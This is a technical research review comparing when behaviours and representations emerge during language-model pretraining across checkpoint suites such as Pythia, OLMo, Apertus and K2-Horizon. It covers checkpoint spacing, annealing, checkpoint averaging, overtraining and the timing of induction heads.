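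Spacing also limits how precisely a researcher can measure the length and timing of an event that does show up. If *k* consecutive checkpoints fall inside the event, it lasted between (*k* − 1)*d* and (*k* + 1)*d* tokens. With one low checkpoint and a spacing of 210 billion tokens, the low period could have lasted anywhere from a moment to almost 420 billion tokens. The date of a transition from one stage to the next is uncertain by the full gap between the checkpoints on either side, and a change that took the entire gap looks as sudden as one that took a single step.

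Evenly spaced checkpoints give a fair estimate of the share of training a model spends in each state. If 12 of 40 checkpoints are low, the model was probably in the low state for about 30% of training, whether in one long period or in hundreds of short ones. The reversals in Apertus therefore suggest that its low periods were either long or frequent.

### False stage boundaries

Short reversals can also look like lasting changes. Someone with only the OLMo 3 32B checkpoints at 2.19 and 2.21 trillion tokens would see accuracy rise from 0% to 81.7% and might conclude that the model had just learned to ignore the pattern.

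More checkpoints help only if they are close enough together. Suppose a model spends 30% of training in a low state, in periods so much shorter than the gap between checkpoints that each checkpoint is low or high independently of the last. The chance of four consecutive checkpoints being low, low, high, high is 0.3² × 0.7², or 4.4%. A suite of 40 checkpoints contains 37 such groups of four, so one or two of them should show this pattern by chance and look like a boundary between two stages.

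Wen and colleagues left out mid-training so that all the checkpoints would come from the same shuffled data. That is true of OLMo 3's checkpoints but not of Apertus's. Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509* describes "a staged curriculum of web, code and math data", and Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that changes in this mixture made the loss jump. They also doubled the batch size after 8 trillion tokens for the 8B model and 4.4 trillion for the 70B. A change in behaviour near one of these points could be a response to the new data mixture or batch size. Their runs had no major loss spikes, however, so spikes can't explain the reversals in Apertus.

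### Gaps in MultiBERTs, Pythia and Apertus

Three gaps affect results from earlier sections:

| Gap | Tokens seen at each end | Examples of what it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs, steps 0 to 20,000 | 0 and 2.6 billion | the early rise in agreement between seeds |
| Pythia, steps 512 to 1,000 | 1.1 and 2.1 billion | the speed at which verb agreement improves |
| Apertus 8B, start to first checkpoint | 0 and 210 billion | the transition away from word-frequency predictions |

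In Pythia, the first two of Fehlauer and colleagues' four stages end after about 0.5 billion tokens. The MultiBERTs checkpoint gap is about five times as long as those two stages combined.

The gap between the Pythia checkpoints covers few tokens, but Pythia 1B's accuracy on simple verb agreement rose from 50% to 80% within it. The improvement could have taken 10 steps or all 488, so we can't tell from the suite whether the transition was sudden or gradual.

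The first Apertus 8B checkpoint has about the same token count as Pythia's step 100,000, which is 70% of the way through Pythia's training. As a share of training, the checkpoint comes much earlier, at 1.4%, which corresponds to Pythia's step 2,000. Even by step 2,000, Pythia's match with word frequencies would already have peaked and its readout gone through its main reorganisation.

For example, this gap affects estimates of when *persona vectors* form during pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had each checkpoint write about a character with a given trait, such as malice, and about a character with the opposite trait. They subtracted the average hidden state for the second set of texts from the average for the first. Adding the resulting vector to the model's hidden states as it writes should make its text more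 malicious.

In OLMo 3 7B, the method first worked after about 13 billion tokens, 0.22% of the way through pretraining. In Apertus 8B, it worked at the first available checkpoint, which comes after about 16 times as many tokens. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could therefore confirm that the vectors exist early in Apertus's pretraining, but not determine when they form. In OLMo 3 too, the vectors may have formed before the method could detect them, because it needs a model that already writes coherent text.

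### The effect of leaving out the first checkpoints

Missing checkpoints can also change what an analysis finds at the checkpoints that remain. He and colleagues showed this with the sparse dictionary they fitted to the readout of Pythia 1B. They called a feature "early-decaying" if it was strong early in training and clearly weaker late. In the original dictionary, which included step 0, 24.1% of the features were early-decaying.

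They then fitted a new dictionary to 32 checkpoints of the same model, starting at step 256. The share of early-decaying features fell to 0.02%.

When He and colleagues ignored everything before step 256 in the original dictionary, 25.4% of its features were still early-decaying by the same definition. The decline was therefore visible in the later checkpoints and had not already finished by step 256. The new dictionary divided the readout into different features, and 91% of them were strongest at its first checkpoint but never fell below half of that strength.

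The OLMo 2 7B dictionary has hardly any early-decaying features, unlike Pythia 1B's. But its first checkpoint is at step 150, after about 0.6 billion tokens, which is slightly more than Pythia had seen by step 256. The different starting points could alone explain the difference, although the control does not show that the two models develop alike. A fair comparison would fit both dictionaries to checkpoints that begin at a similar point in training.

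### Dense retraining

One remedy is to train the model again and save checkpoints more often. Dahiya and Blondin's *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (2026) covers the first 10,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 10 steps to step 100, every 50 to step 3,000 and every 200 after that. It has 104 checkpoints, compared with 21 in the original suite over the same steps. In the new run, the temporary error on repeated names is worst at step 2,850. The original suite's checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 3,000 are too far apart to locate the peak this precisely.

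The timing of a change in the new run may not hold for the original run. Dahiya and Blondin compared the two runs' loss on unseen text and found a difference of 0.287 at step 1,000, but at most 0.056 from step 2,000 onwards. The runs were therefore least alike in the period when many early changes occur. The original model's lowest measured accuracy on the name task was at step 2,000. If its accuracy fell and recovered only once, the true low point lies between steps 1,000 and 3,000, which is consistent with step 2,850 but doesn't confirm it.

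Ai2 used the same remedy in its early-training release of OLMo 2 1B. The new checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, while those at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 of the official run are 21 billion apart. An event lasting 10 billion tokens would have about a 48% chance of appearing in the official checkpoints and would be certain to appear in the new ones. But the first new checkpoint after the start was trained on as much text as Pythia at step 1,000, so the release still misses the earliest changes.

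Ai2 suggests comparing the two runs at the three checkpoints they share. Close agreement there would be good evidence that the new run can stand in for the old one, provided the quantity being measured changes smoothly. But if behaviour reverses as quickly as it does in OLMo 3 32B, two equally typical runs could disagree at all three checkpoints.

Researchers could study a reversal late in the run without retraining from the start, which is impractical for a 32B model. They could resume OLMo 3 32B from the checkpoint at 2.17 trillion tokens, with its saved optimiser state and the original data order, and save every 50 steps for the next 4,000 or so. This would show how quickly the preference for counting takes over and how long it lasts. A second copy, trained on the same documents in a new order, would test the proposed role of the data. If the reversal recurred in the first copy but not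 in the second, the order of the text would be a likely cause. If it recurred in neither, small numerical differences between runs might be enough to determine which rule the model follows.

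## Whether findings from Pythia carry over to long, annealed training runs

Each Pythia model trained on 300 billion tokens. OLMo 2 7B trained on 13 times as many tokens, and K2-Horizon 3.7B on 73 times as many. Both finished with a separate phase that used selected data and a falling learning rate. These differences should matter little for changes in the first few billion tokens, but they could alter much of what happens late in training.

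### Tokens per parameter

A model is overtrained if it was trained on many more tokens than would minimise its loss for the compute spent. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of compute.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
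| Pythia 70M | 70M | 0.3T | 4,300 |
| Pythia 410M | 410M | 0.3T | 730 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 1.4B | 0.3T | 210 |
| Pythia 12B | 12B | 0.3T | 25 |
| Amber | 6.7B | 1.26T | 190 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7B | 3.9T | 560 |
| Apertus 8B | 8B | 15T | 1,900 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 3.8B | 21.9T | 5,800 |

All but the largest Pythia models are overtrained. The smallest was trained on more tokens per parameter than Apertus 8B. The K2-Horizon figure leaves out the input embeddings and the readout, which the parameter counts in Pythia's model names include. With them included, K2-Horizon 3.7B has 5.06 billion parameters and about 4,300 training tokens per parameter, the same ratio as Pythia 70M.

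Every Pythia model was trained on the same number of tokens, so the smallest model is the most overtrained. When small Pythia models get worse late in training and large ones do not, the cause could be either size or overtraining.

Comparing Pythia models at the same number of training tokens per parameter doesn't separate the effect of that ratio from the effect of the learning-rate schedule, because models of different sizes reach the ratio at different points in the schedule. Pythia 70M reaches 25 tokens per parameter at about step 830, while its learning rate is still warming up, whereas the 12B model reaches that ratio at the end of training, after its learning rate has finished falling. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train each model size on several token budgets, with a complete learning-rate schedule for each.

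### Annealing and mid-training

Annealing means lowering the learning rate towards the end of training. Mid-training usually combines it with a switch to selected data.

Ai2 planned a cosine decay over 5 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 7B but stopped it early, when the learning rate was still about a fifth of its peak. It then lowered the rate linearly to zero over 50 billion tokens of filtered web pages, reference works, instructions and mathematics. The model's average score on ten benchmarks rose from 53.0 to 62.9.

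To find out how much of such a gain comes from the learning rate alone, Walsh and colleagues also annealed the 7B model on its ordinary pretraining data:

| Data during annealing | Multiple-choice tests | Tests with written answers | MMLU | Maths, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no annealing | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| ordinary pretraining data | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| selected web pages, reference works, maths and instructions | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

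Annealing on ordinary data raised the multiple-choice average by 4.4 points, although the model saw only about 1% more text. It did not help with maths, where the score fell by 1.5 points, a difference of three questions. The improvement in maths came from the selected data.

An ability that appears between the last pretraining checkpoint and the finished model could therefore come from either change. On the test of how-to instructions in *How2Everything*, OLMo 2 1B scored 1.59 after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and 6.39 after mid-training on 50 billion more, so someone who followed only the pretraining checkpoints would miss most of the improvement.

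A checkpoint's loss also depends on its current learning rate. Walsh and colleagues trained four copies of OLMo 2 7B with peak learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 12 × 10⁻⁴. The higher rates gave a lower loss at first and a higher loss later. But when the researchers annealed a checkpoint from each run after 300 billion tokens, lowering its learning rate to zero, all four ended with nearly the same loss.

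For this reason, a checkpoint trained at a constant high learning rate is not directly comparable to an annealed one. The annealed model may do better without having learned much more. A fairer comparison would be to take several checkpoints from a run and anneal a copy of each for the same number of tokens on the same data.

K2-Horizon makes such comparisons harder because several things change at once during mid-training. *K2-Horizon* reports that the five larger models start this stage from an average of checkpoints, and their learning rate then falls to a tenth of its peak over about 1.1 trillion tokens. At the same time, the developers raise the maximum text length from 8,000 tokens to 32,000 and add more reasoning, code and records of agents at work to the training data. Later parts of mid-training extend the maximum length to 512,000 tokens. A shift in behaviour during this period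 could come from any of these changes.

### How averaging imitates a falling learning rate

Averaging several checkpoints has much the same effect as annealing. Take four checkpoints, θ₁ to θ₄, and let *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ be the changes in the weights from each to the next. Their average is

$$\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3+\theta_4}{4}=\theta_1+\tfrac34u_1+\tfrac12u_2+\tfrac14u_3$$

Later weight changes count less in a checkpoint average, just as later updates are smaller when the learning rate falls. Averaging isn't exactly equivalent to lowering the learning rate, because a lower rate would have led to different weights and therefore different gradients. For K2-Horizon 3.7B, the average covers four checkpoints spread over 12,000 steps, or about 239 billion tokens.

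Averaging checkpoints should therefore help most before annealing, and the evidence supports this. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging checkpoints from training at a constant learning rate improved models, the largest of which had more than 100 billion parameters. *Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training* (2026) found consistent gains while the learning rate was stable but much smaller ones once it began to fall, and links the drop in gains to checkpoints becoming more alike. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) summarises earlier work in which averaging helped more with high learning rates and widely spaced checkpoints.

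Averaging checkpoints from late in training has given mixed results. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested 22 such averages and found small gains in German and small losses in English. The base model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is an average of the last six checkpoints, which are only 25 steps apart, with more weight on the later ones. The paper reports that such averages consistently beat every checkpoint that went into them.

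OLMo 2 averages separate branches instead of successive checkpoints. The 7B model combines three branches. The 13B and 32B models each combine four, of which three were trained on 100 billion tokens and one on 300 billion. In tests with six data mixes, a model averaged from three branches beat the best single branch by 0.3 to 2.0 points on multiple-choice questions. Walsh and colleagues conclude that averaging never does worse than the best branch, but with one of the six mixes, accuracy on a set of 200 maths questions fell from 60.5% to 43.0%.

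A study of OLMo 2 7B can trace the shared pretraining path and, if the checkpoints are available, each of the three branches that follow. But the final model is produced by averaging the branches' weights, without any further training. If a circuit differed between a branch and the final model, researchers would have to test whether averaging caused the difference.

Researchers can also use checkpoint averaging to study training. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) found that scores often fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints, and tested averaging 2 to 20 checkpoints to steady the scores. Averaging many checkpoints would also blur any real change that happened across them, so it suits slow trends better than sudden transitions.

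### Late stability and the learning rate

The learning-rate schedule can produce what looks like a late stage of development, even if nothing in the model has settled. In PolyPythias, for example, the speed at which the probes' directions changed roughly followed the learning rate.

Suppose a measurement changed at each step in proportion to the learning rate. With a cosine decay to a tenth of the peak learning rate, like Amber's, about 76% of the change would come in the first half of training and only 7% in the last quarter. The curve would flatten as the learning rate fell, and a researcher might conclude that the model had finished developing.

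Suites with long stretches at a constant learning rate can be used to check whether Pythia's late stability comes from its learning rate schedule. If a measurement levels off in Apertus or K2-Horizon while the learning rate is still at its peak, the schedule can't be the reason. If it keeps changing until annealing begins, the schedule probably explains at least part of Pythia's stability.

### When more pretraining makes a fine-tuned model worse

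Annealing is also central to a dispute about whether too much pretraining can harm a model. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned six checkpoints from each of OLMo-1B, OLMo 2 7B and Amber. They used two datasets of instructions with example answers and, separately, one that teaches a model to answer questions about images. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that worked best on the fine-tuning task. They then tested general abilities, such as answering science questions and using common sense.

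| Suite | Tokens at the six checkpoints | Result after fine-tuning on instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.04T, 0.5T, 1.5T, 1.9T, 2.4T, 3.1T | worse at 3.1T than at 2.4T |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.08T, 0.5T, 1.9T, 2.5T, 3.1T, 3.9T | no harm found up to 3T |
| Amber | 0.12T to 1.3T | no harm claimed |

The base OLMo-1B model kept improving throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning on the Anthropic-HH instructions, the 3.1-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse than the 2.4-trillion-token one at following instructions and about 2% worse on ARC. The later checkpoint was only about as good as the one from 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this decline "catastrophic overtraining."

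With the image data, the model's score on image questions kept rising with more pretraining, but the model lost more of its general ability. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it scored worse than checkpoints with less pretraining.

Springer and colleagues say that the harm in OLMo-1B begins at about 2.5 trillion tokens, but they tested no checkpoint between 2.4 and 3.1 trillion. Their evidence for a decline beyond 2.4 trillion comes from one checkpoint of one pretraining run, although they averaged over three fine-tuning runs.

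The 7B results don't show that larger models are safe. OLMo-1B had about 2,500 tokens per parameter at the proposed turning point, while OLMo 2 7B ends with 560 and Amber with 190. If the turning point depends on this ratio, a 7B model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach it. The Amber results also need checking because Springer and colleagues list a checkpoint numbered 410, but according to He and colleagues, the public ones run only from 0 to 359.

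### Growing sensitivity to changes in the weights

Springer and colleagues propose that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. To test this, they trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the finished weights.

The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. At first, the original model's improvement outweighed this growing damage, so the noisy model also got better. Later, the damage grew faster than the original model improved, so the noisy model got worse. With more noise, this decline began earlier.

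They explain the turning point with a simple linear network that learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. For a feature of strength σ, the noisy model's loss changes by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma)\,\sigma$$

where *d* is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. Learning the feature lowers the loss by σ², but noise in the weights that carry it adds 2*d*γ²σ. If 2*d*γ² is 1, a feature of strength 3 lowers the noisy model's loss by 6, and one of strength 2 lowers it by 2. A feature of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25, although it improves the original model. Weak features, learned last, are therefore not worth their added sensitivity.

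Fine-tuning doesn't change a model at random, so the researchers also fine-tuned the small models. With a fixed learning rate, models pretrained for longer again lost more general ability. Choosing the best rate for each model helped in some cases. But on four of the six highlighted datasets, the models with the longest pretraining still predicted ordinary web text worse after fine-tuning than models with less pretraining. On two datasets, they also did worse on the new task. A lower learning rate can protect general abilities, but the model may then learn less of the new task.

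### Token count or learning-rate decay

Springer and colleagues acknowledge that their OLMo-1B result doesn't separate the effect of longer training from that of a lower learning rate, because all the checkpoints come from one run in which the learning rate decays. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that this decay is the main cause of the result.

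Their explanation depends on sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, sharpness tends to rise to a stability limit of about 2/η and stay near it. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises this limit tenfold. A sharper model changes more during fine-tuning and loses more of its earlier abilities. Language model training uses Adam and small batches, so the limit applies only loosely.

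Computing sharpness directly is too expensive for large models. Rofin and colleagues instead add random noise ε to the weights and measure how far the predictions move:

$$S(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big[D\big(p_{\theta+\varepsilon}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Measurements in five models with public checkpoints show that sensitivity increased as the learning rate fell. The most informative cases are Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, which train at a constant learning rate for most of the run. Their sensitivity stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose sharply. From that point, fine-tuning SmolLM3 also did more damage and changed its hidden states more.

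Both models trained on a great deal of text at a constant learning rate without becoming more sensitive, which is strong evidence that more tokens alone do not make a model fragile. But the researchers acknowledge that the link between decay and sharpness is correlational. Apertus also changed its data mixture during training, which could have contributed. SmolLM3's public checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart, so the researchers can date its change only to within that gap.

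Learning-rate decay could still explain why the small models that Springer and colleagues trained were more sensitive after longer training. Every model finished with a learning rate of zero, which seems to contradict this explanation, but a longer cosine schedule spends more steps at low rates. The 128-billion-token run had 32 times as many low-rate steps as the 4-billion-token run, giving sharpness more time to build up.

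Springer and colleagues also found that sharpness could not fully explain their results. It predicted the effect of small weight changes well, but larger changes did much more damage than it predicted. This is less of a problem for Rofin and colleagues' measure, which uses noise of a finite size instead of the curvature at a single point.

K2-Horizon 7B could help settle the question. It trained on about 22 trillion tokens, which is more tokens per parameter than OLMo-1B had seen at its turning point, and its learning rate stayed at the peak throughout pretraining. Researchers could fine-tune several of its pretraining checkpoints in the same way. If the later ones lost more of their abilities, token count would matter even without learning-rate decay. If the loss of abilities grew only during mid-training, decay would be the more likely cause, though researchers would still have to rule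 out the new data introduced in that stage.

The dispute also affects advice to developers. Rofin and colleagues recommend fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate that still lets the model learn the new task, and suggest shortening or skipping learning-rate decay during pretraining. But annealing clearly improves OLMo 2's base models, so a developer who skipped it would give up some of that gain to make fine-tuning safer. Rofin and colleagues compared models matched by training loss on the fine-tuning data, so their results don't show which choice gives the best final model.

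### Persona directions in OLMo 3 and Apertus

Some newer studies follow long runs directly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested four traits (malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humour) at 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. The direction for malice was close to full strength by about 12 billion tokens, but the direction for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

Directions taken from checkpoints within the first 100 billion tokens of training could also steer the finished chat model towards a trait, even after mid-training and several rounds of fine-tuning.

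The directions still changed considerably. The earliest had a cosine similarity (1 means identical) of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pretraining. This is far above chance, since the similarity of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 0.02. The directions changed most early in training and then gradually settled. The falling learning rate may explain part of the later slowdown.

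Moskvoretskii and colleagues report broadly similar results for Apertus 8B, which has a different tokenizer, data mixture and schedule. The findings are therefore less likely to be specific to OLMo 3.

The directions appear in the first 0.22% of OLMo 3 7B's pretraining. The same amount of training would be more than 4% of a Pythia run, so a small percentage can be due to a long run as much as to fast learning.

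### Social bias through mid-training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* follows OLMo 2 models of three sizes through pretraining, mid-training and later fine-tuning, and compares them with Pythia 1B. Its two main tests check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to one with the stereotype reversed, for example by comparing "lazy" with "diligent" in a sentence about Italians.

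In both families, bias rose early in pretraining and then stayed fairly level. Mid-training, which combines annealing with new data, changed some kinds of bias slightly but had little effect overall. But OLMo 2 1B's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 3.3% to 43.8% during the same stage.

The study also counted how often the relevant words occur together in each model's training data. From step 2,000 onwards, both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B reliably showed a stronger preference for stereotypes whose words were more strongly linked in the data. Step 2,000 is about 4.2 billion tokens for both models because their batches contain the same number of tokens. This is the closest match in timing between Pythia and a longer run in any of these studies, but it marks when a correlation became detectable, not when bias appeared.

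OLMo 2 1B's bias rose most steeply within the first 130,000 steps. These steps make up 7% of its pretraining but cover about 273 billion tokens, nearly as many as a whole Pythia run.

Overall bias scores varied little across the ten Pythia 410M seeds, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.8 points on the two tests, but scores for bias about physical appearance varied by more than 19 points on one test. The pattern over training is therefore much more reliable than the size of any particular bias in one model.

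Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, compare checkpoints another way. They record hidden states for words in example sentences and test whether those states cluster in the same way as the words' meanings in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of related senses. The test depends on how the hidden states connect to each other and not on their absolute scale, so it should not be distorted if their size changes during annealing. For OLMo, it uses only 358 examples, grouped around "break", "cut", "run" and "play", so it covers a small part of the language.

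### Tested, changed and untested findings

Only some of the main Pythia findings have a test on a longer run:

| Finding in Pythia | Longer run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bias rises early, then levels off | OLMo 2 1B, 7B and 13B | same pattern, including through mid-training |
| Hidden states expand, then compress | OLMo 2 1B and 7B | same order by effective rank, but 1B differs on an information measure |
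| Models temporarily prefer the repeated name | OLMo-1B | below chance early, but only two checkpoints |
| The readout reorganises within about 3 billion tokens | OLMo 2 7B | much later, more gradual and less distinct |
| Weight norms rise, then fall | OLMo 7B 0724 | fall throughout |
| Predictions move from word frequency to longer contexts | none | untested |
| Seeds converge, diverge and slowly reconverge | none | untested |
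| Circuits keep their division of labour when heads change roles | none | untested |
| Weight statistics pass through five states | none | untested |

Researchers could test the finding about circuits with existing checkpoints. Testing two of the other findings requires several seeds, which no long run has. Testing the shift from word frequency to longer contexts requires very early checkpoints, which Olmo 3 lacks. He et al. also rejected TinyLlama, a small open model, because its first intermediate checkpoint comes only after 10 billion tokens.

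Annealing is unlikely to affect these early findings. With a cosine decay over 300 billion tokens, the learning rate is still above 99% of its peak after 10 billion, and in a longer run it has fallen even less by that point. Overtraining can't affect them either, since a model isn't yet overtrained in its first few billion tokens. The late findings, such as compression and falling weight norms, are the most likely to change with the length and schedule of a run.

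However, the start of a modern run differs from Pythia's in other ways. K2-Horizon 3.7B warms up its learning rate over 3,000 steps of 19.9 million tokens each, or about 60 billion tokens, compared with 3 billion in Pythia. Pythia's seeds begin to reconverge at about 4.2 billion tokens. At that token count, K2-Horizon is at step 211 and its learning rate is only 7% of its peak. To test the effect of this slower start, researchers could train several seeds of a small model with K2-Horizon's warm-up and batch size, save frequent checkpoints, and stop after about 100 billion tokens instead of completing the run.

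## Which findings recurred across suites, and what sets their timing

Most findings that researchers have retested in a second suite have recurred, at least in part. The order of events is usually similar, but the timing often differs by a factor of ten or more. No single unit, whether steps, tokens, share of training or position relative to warm-up, makes all the timings match.

### Ten findings and their retests

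A retest is most convincing when the model has a different corpus, tokenizer and training recipe. PolyPythias share all three with Pythia, so agreement among them shows only that a finding doesn't depend on the random seed. The verdicts below are based on retests outside the original model family. Loss spikes are not in the table because most of them don't mark a stage of development.

| Finding | First seen in | Retested on other data and code | Most runs at one size | Largest public model | Verdict |
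|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions move from word frequency to longer contexts | GPT-2 | Pythia, Stanford GPT-2, Mamba, RWKV | 10 | 12B | recurred |
| Induction heads form early | Anthropic's models | Pythia, GPT-2 | 3 | 6.9B | recurred |
| Attention to grammatical partners rises before grammar scores | BERT | Pythia, GPT-2 | 3 | at least 410M | recurred |
| Models temporarily prefer the repeated name | Pythia | Stanford GPT-2, OLMo-1B | 10, with 4 sets of initial weights | 1B | recurred in part |
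| The readout reorganises early | Pythia | OLMo 2 7B | 1 | 7B | recurred in part |
| Effective rank falls, rises and falls again | Pythia | OLMo 2 | 1 | 12B | recurred |
| Seeds converge, diverge and slowly reconverge | PolyPythias | MultiBERTs, last two stages only | 5 | 410M | recurred in part |
| Weight statistics pass through five states | PolyPythias | none | 10 | 410M | untested |
| Small models get worse late in training | Pythia | an OLMo-style 14M model | 10 | 410M | contradicted |
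| Models briefly switch to a shallow rule | OLMo 3 | Apertus | 1 | 70B | recurred |

The late decline of small models is "contradicted" only in the sense that it isn't universal. The decline recurred across seeds in Pythia, and the result from the OLMo-style model doesn't make that finding less reliable.

The grammar result that Chen and colleagues found in BERT extends to other models. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, measured attention between grammatically related words in Pythia and in their own GPT-2 models. This attention rose suddenly before BLiMP scores improved.

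Some of the retests are less independent than they look. The same researchers used the same method on both suites to study the name task, the readout, agreement between seeds and the brief reversals, so any flaw in that method would affect both results.

### Induction heads: between steps and tokens

The most systematic test of timing is Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider's *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025). They trained GPT-2 models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each, varying the number of sequences per batch, *B*, and the number of tokens per sequence, *C*. At each checkpoint, they found the head that attended most strongly to the correct token in repeated random sequences. They fitted three straight segments to this attention score over training and took the first bend as the point when induction heads begin to form.

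After adding six Pythia models, for a total of 35, they fitted a formula for the number of steps *U* before that point:

$$U\approx\frac{575{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Both fitted exponents lie between 0 and 1. Exponents of 0 would mean that induction heads always form after the same number of steps, and exponents of 1 would mean that they always form after the same number of tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps before they form by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the sequence length cuts steps by 35% and raises tokens by 30%. Model size had no detectable effect on timing, and two further seeds at six of the settings gave similar results.

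The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts makes the fit look better than it is. Both counts are step counts multiplied by the number of tokens per step, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million, so even poor predictions of the step count would produce a high correlation. When Aoyama and colleagues predicted step counts for models left out of the fit, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variance, which is still a good result.

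The formula may be less accurate at large batch sizes. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 sequences should cut the number of steps by 40%, but in the GPT-2 runs the number fell by only 16%, from about 970 to 810. Steps may therefore be the better measure of timing for large batches. All the Pythia models use the same batch size and sequence length, so comparing them can't show whether this is true.

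The end of warm-up doesn't trigger the formation of induction heads. Warm-up lasted 1% of each GPT-2 run, or 10 million tokens, but in the settings with repeated seeds, induction heads began to form after 21 to 426 million tokens. In Pythia, the formula puts the start at about step 400, well before warm-up ends at step 1,430. Warm-up could still affect the timing, because the GPT-2 runs with fewer tokens per step also warmed up for more steps.

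The training text also matters. Induction heads did not form in models trained on sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, and over 95% of those sequences contained no repeated pair of tokens. But in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum reports that models easily learned induction from artificial sequences of only four tokens. So short sequences of ordinary text probably prevent induction heads from forming because they contain too little repetition.

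### Word forms and word vectors in four suites

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (October 2026) uses 32 pairs of word forms to compare timing in Pythia, GPT-2, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. After "I love", for example, "books." should be more probable than "book.". The full stop rules out continuations such as "book clubs".

In Pythia and GPT-2, the probabilities began to change before about 100 million tokens, which is step 48 in Pythia and step 191 in GPT-2. The preference for the right form levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens in Pythia, by about 10 billion in GPT-2, and between 10 and 100 billion in Olmo 3. In Pythia and Olmo 3, the right form ended up 30 to 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

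These ranges are too wide to show whether the timing depends on steps or tokens. The figure of 100 million tokens is only an upper limit, so the first change could have come at the same step in both suites or at the same token count. The study's Pythia checkpoints also have a gap between steps 3,000 and 13,000 (6 to 27 billion tokens).

The study also tracked how closely the vectors for the test words resembled their final versions. Similarity levelled off after about 100 billion tokens in Pythia and 2 trillion in Olmo 3, which is almost the same share of pretraining (33% and 34%).

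The way the study measures similarity could produce this agreement by itself. Suppose a vector starts near zero and moves the same distance at every step, each time in an unrelated direction. Its cosine similarity to the final vector after *t* of *T* steps is

$$\cos(v_t,v_T)\approx\sqrt{\frac{t}{T}}$$

A third of the way through a run, the similarity to the last checkpoint is 0.58, however long the run is. Dates based on this similarity will therefore tend to come at about the same fraction of training in short and long runs, even for a vector that never settles. A learning rate that falls over the whole run would strengthen this tendency.

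The same problem affects the study's conclusion that models master word forms before word meanings. The study compares when a model ranks the right ending above wrong ones with when a vector stops moving, but a vector can carry meaning while it is still moving. He et al. could recover word categories from Pythia 160M's readout by step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, long before the vectors in this study levelled off.

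### The dates side by side

In this table, "warm-ups" means the date divided by the length of the run's warm-up. A dash means the length isn't known.

| Change | Run | Steps | Tokens | Share of pretraining | Warm-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads begin to form | GPT-2, 1,024 tokens per step | 20,300 | 21M | 2% | 2 |
| | GPT-2, 0.5M tokens per step | 810 | 0.43B | 43% | 43 |
| | Pythia, by the formula | 400 | 0.8B | 0.3% | 0.3 |
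| Effective rank first falls | Pythia | until about 1,430 | 3.0B | 1% | 1 |
| | OLMo 2 7B | until about 2,000 | 8.4B | 0.2% | 1 |
| Readout reorganises | Pythia | 512–1,600 | 1.1–3.4B | 0.4–1.1% | 0.4–1.1 |
| | OLMo 2 7B | 9,000–28,000 | 38–117B | 1–3% | 4.5–14 |
| Model prefers the repeated name | Pythia 160M | 2,000 | 4.2B | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| | Stanford GPT-2 | 1,500 | 0.8B | 0.4% | – |
| | OLMo-1B | 1,000 | 4B | 0.1% | – |
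| Preference for right word forms levels off | Pythia | 480–4,800 | 1–10B | 0.3–3% | 0.3–3 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 2,400–24,000 | 10–100B | 0.2–1.7% | – |

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* reports that the early fall in effective rank coincides with warm-up in both suites. Warm-up therefore fits the timing of this fall best, but showing that it is the cause would require a test that changes only the length of warm-up.

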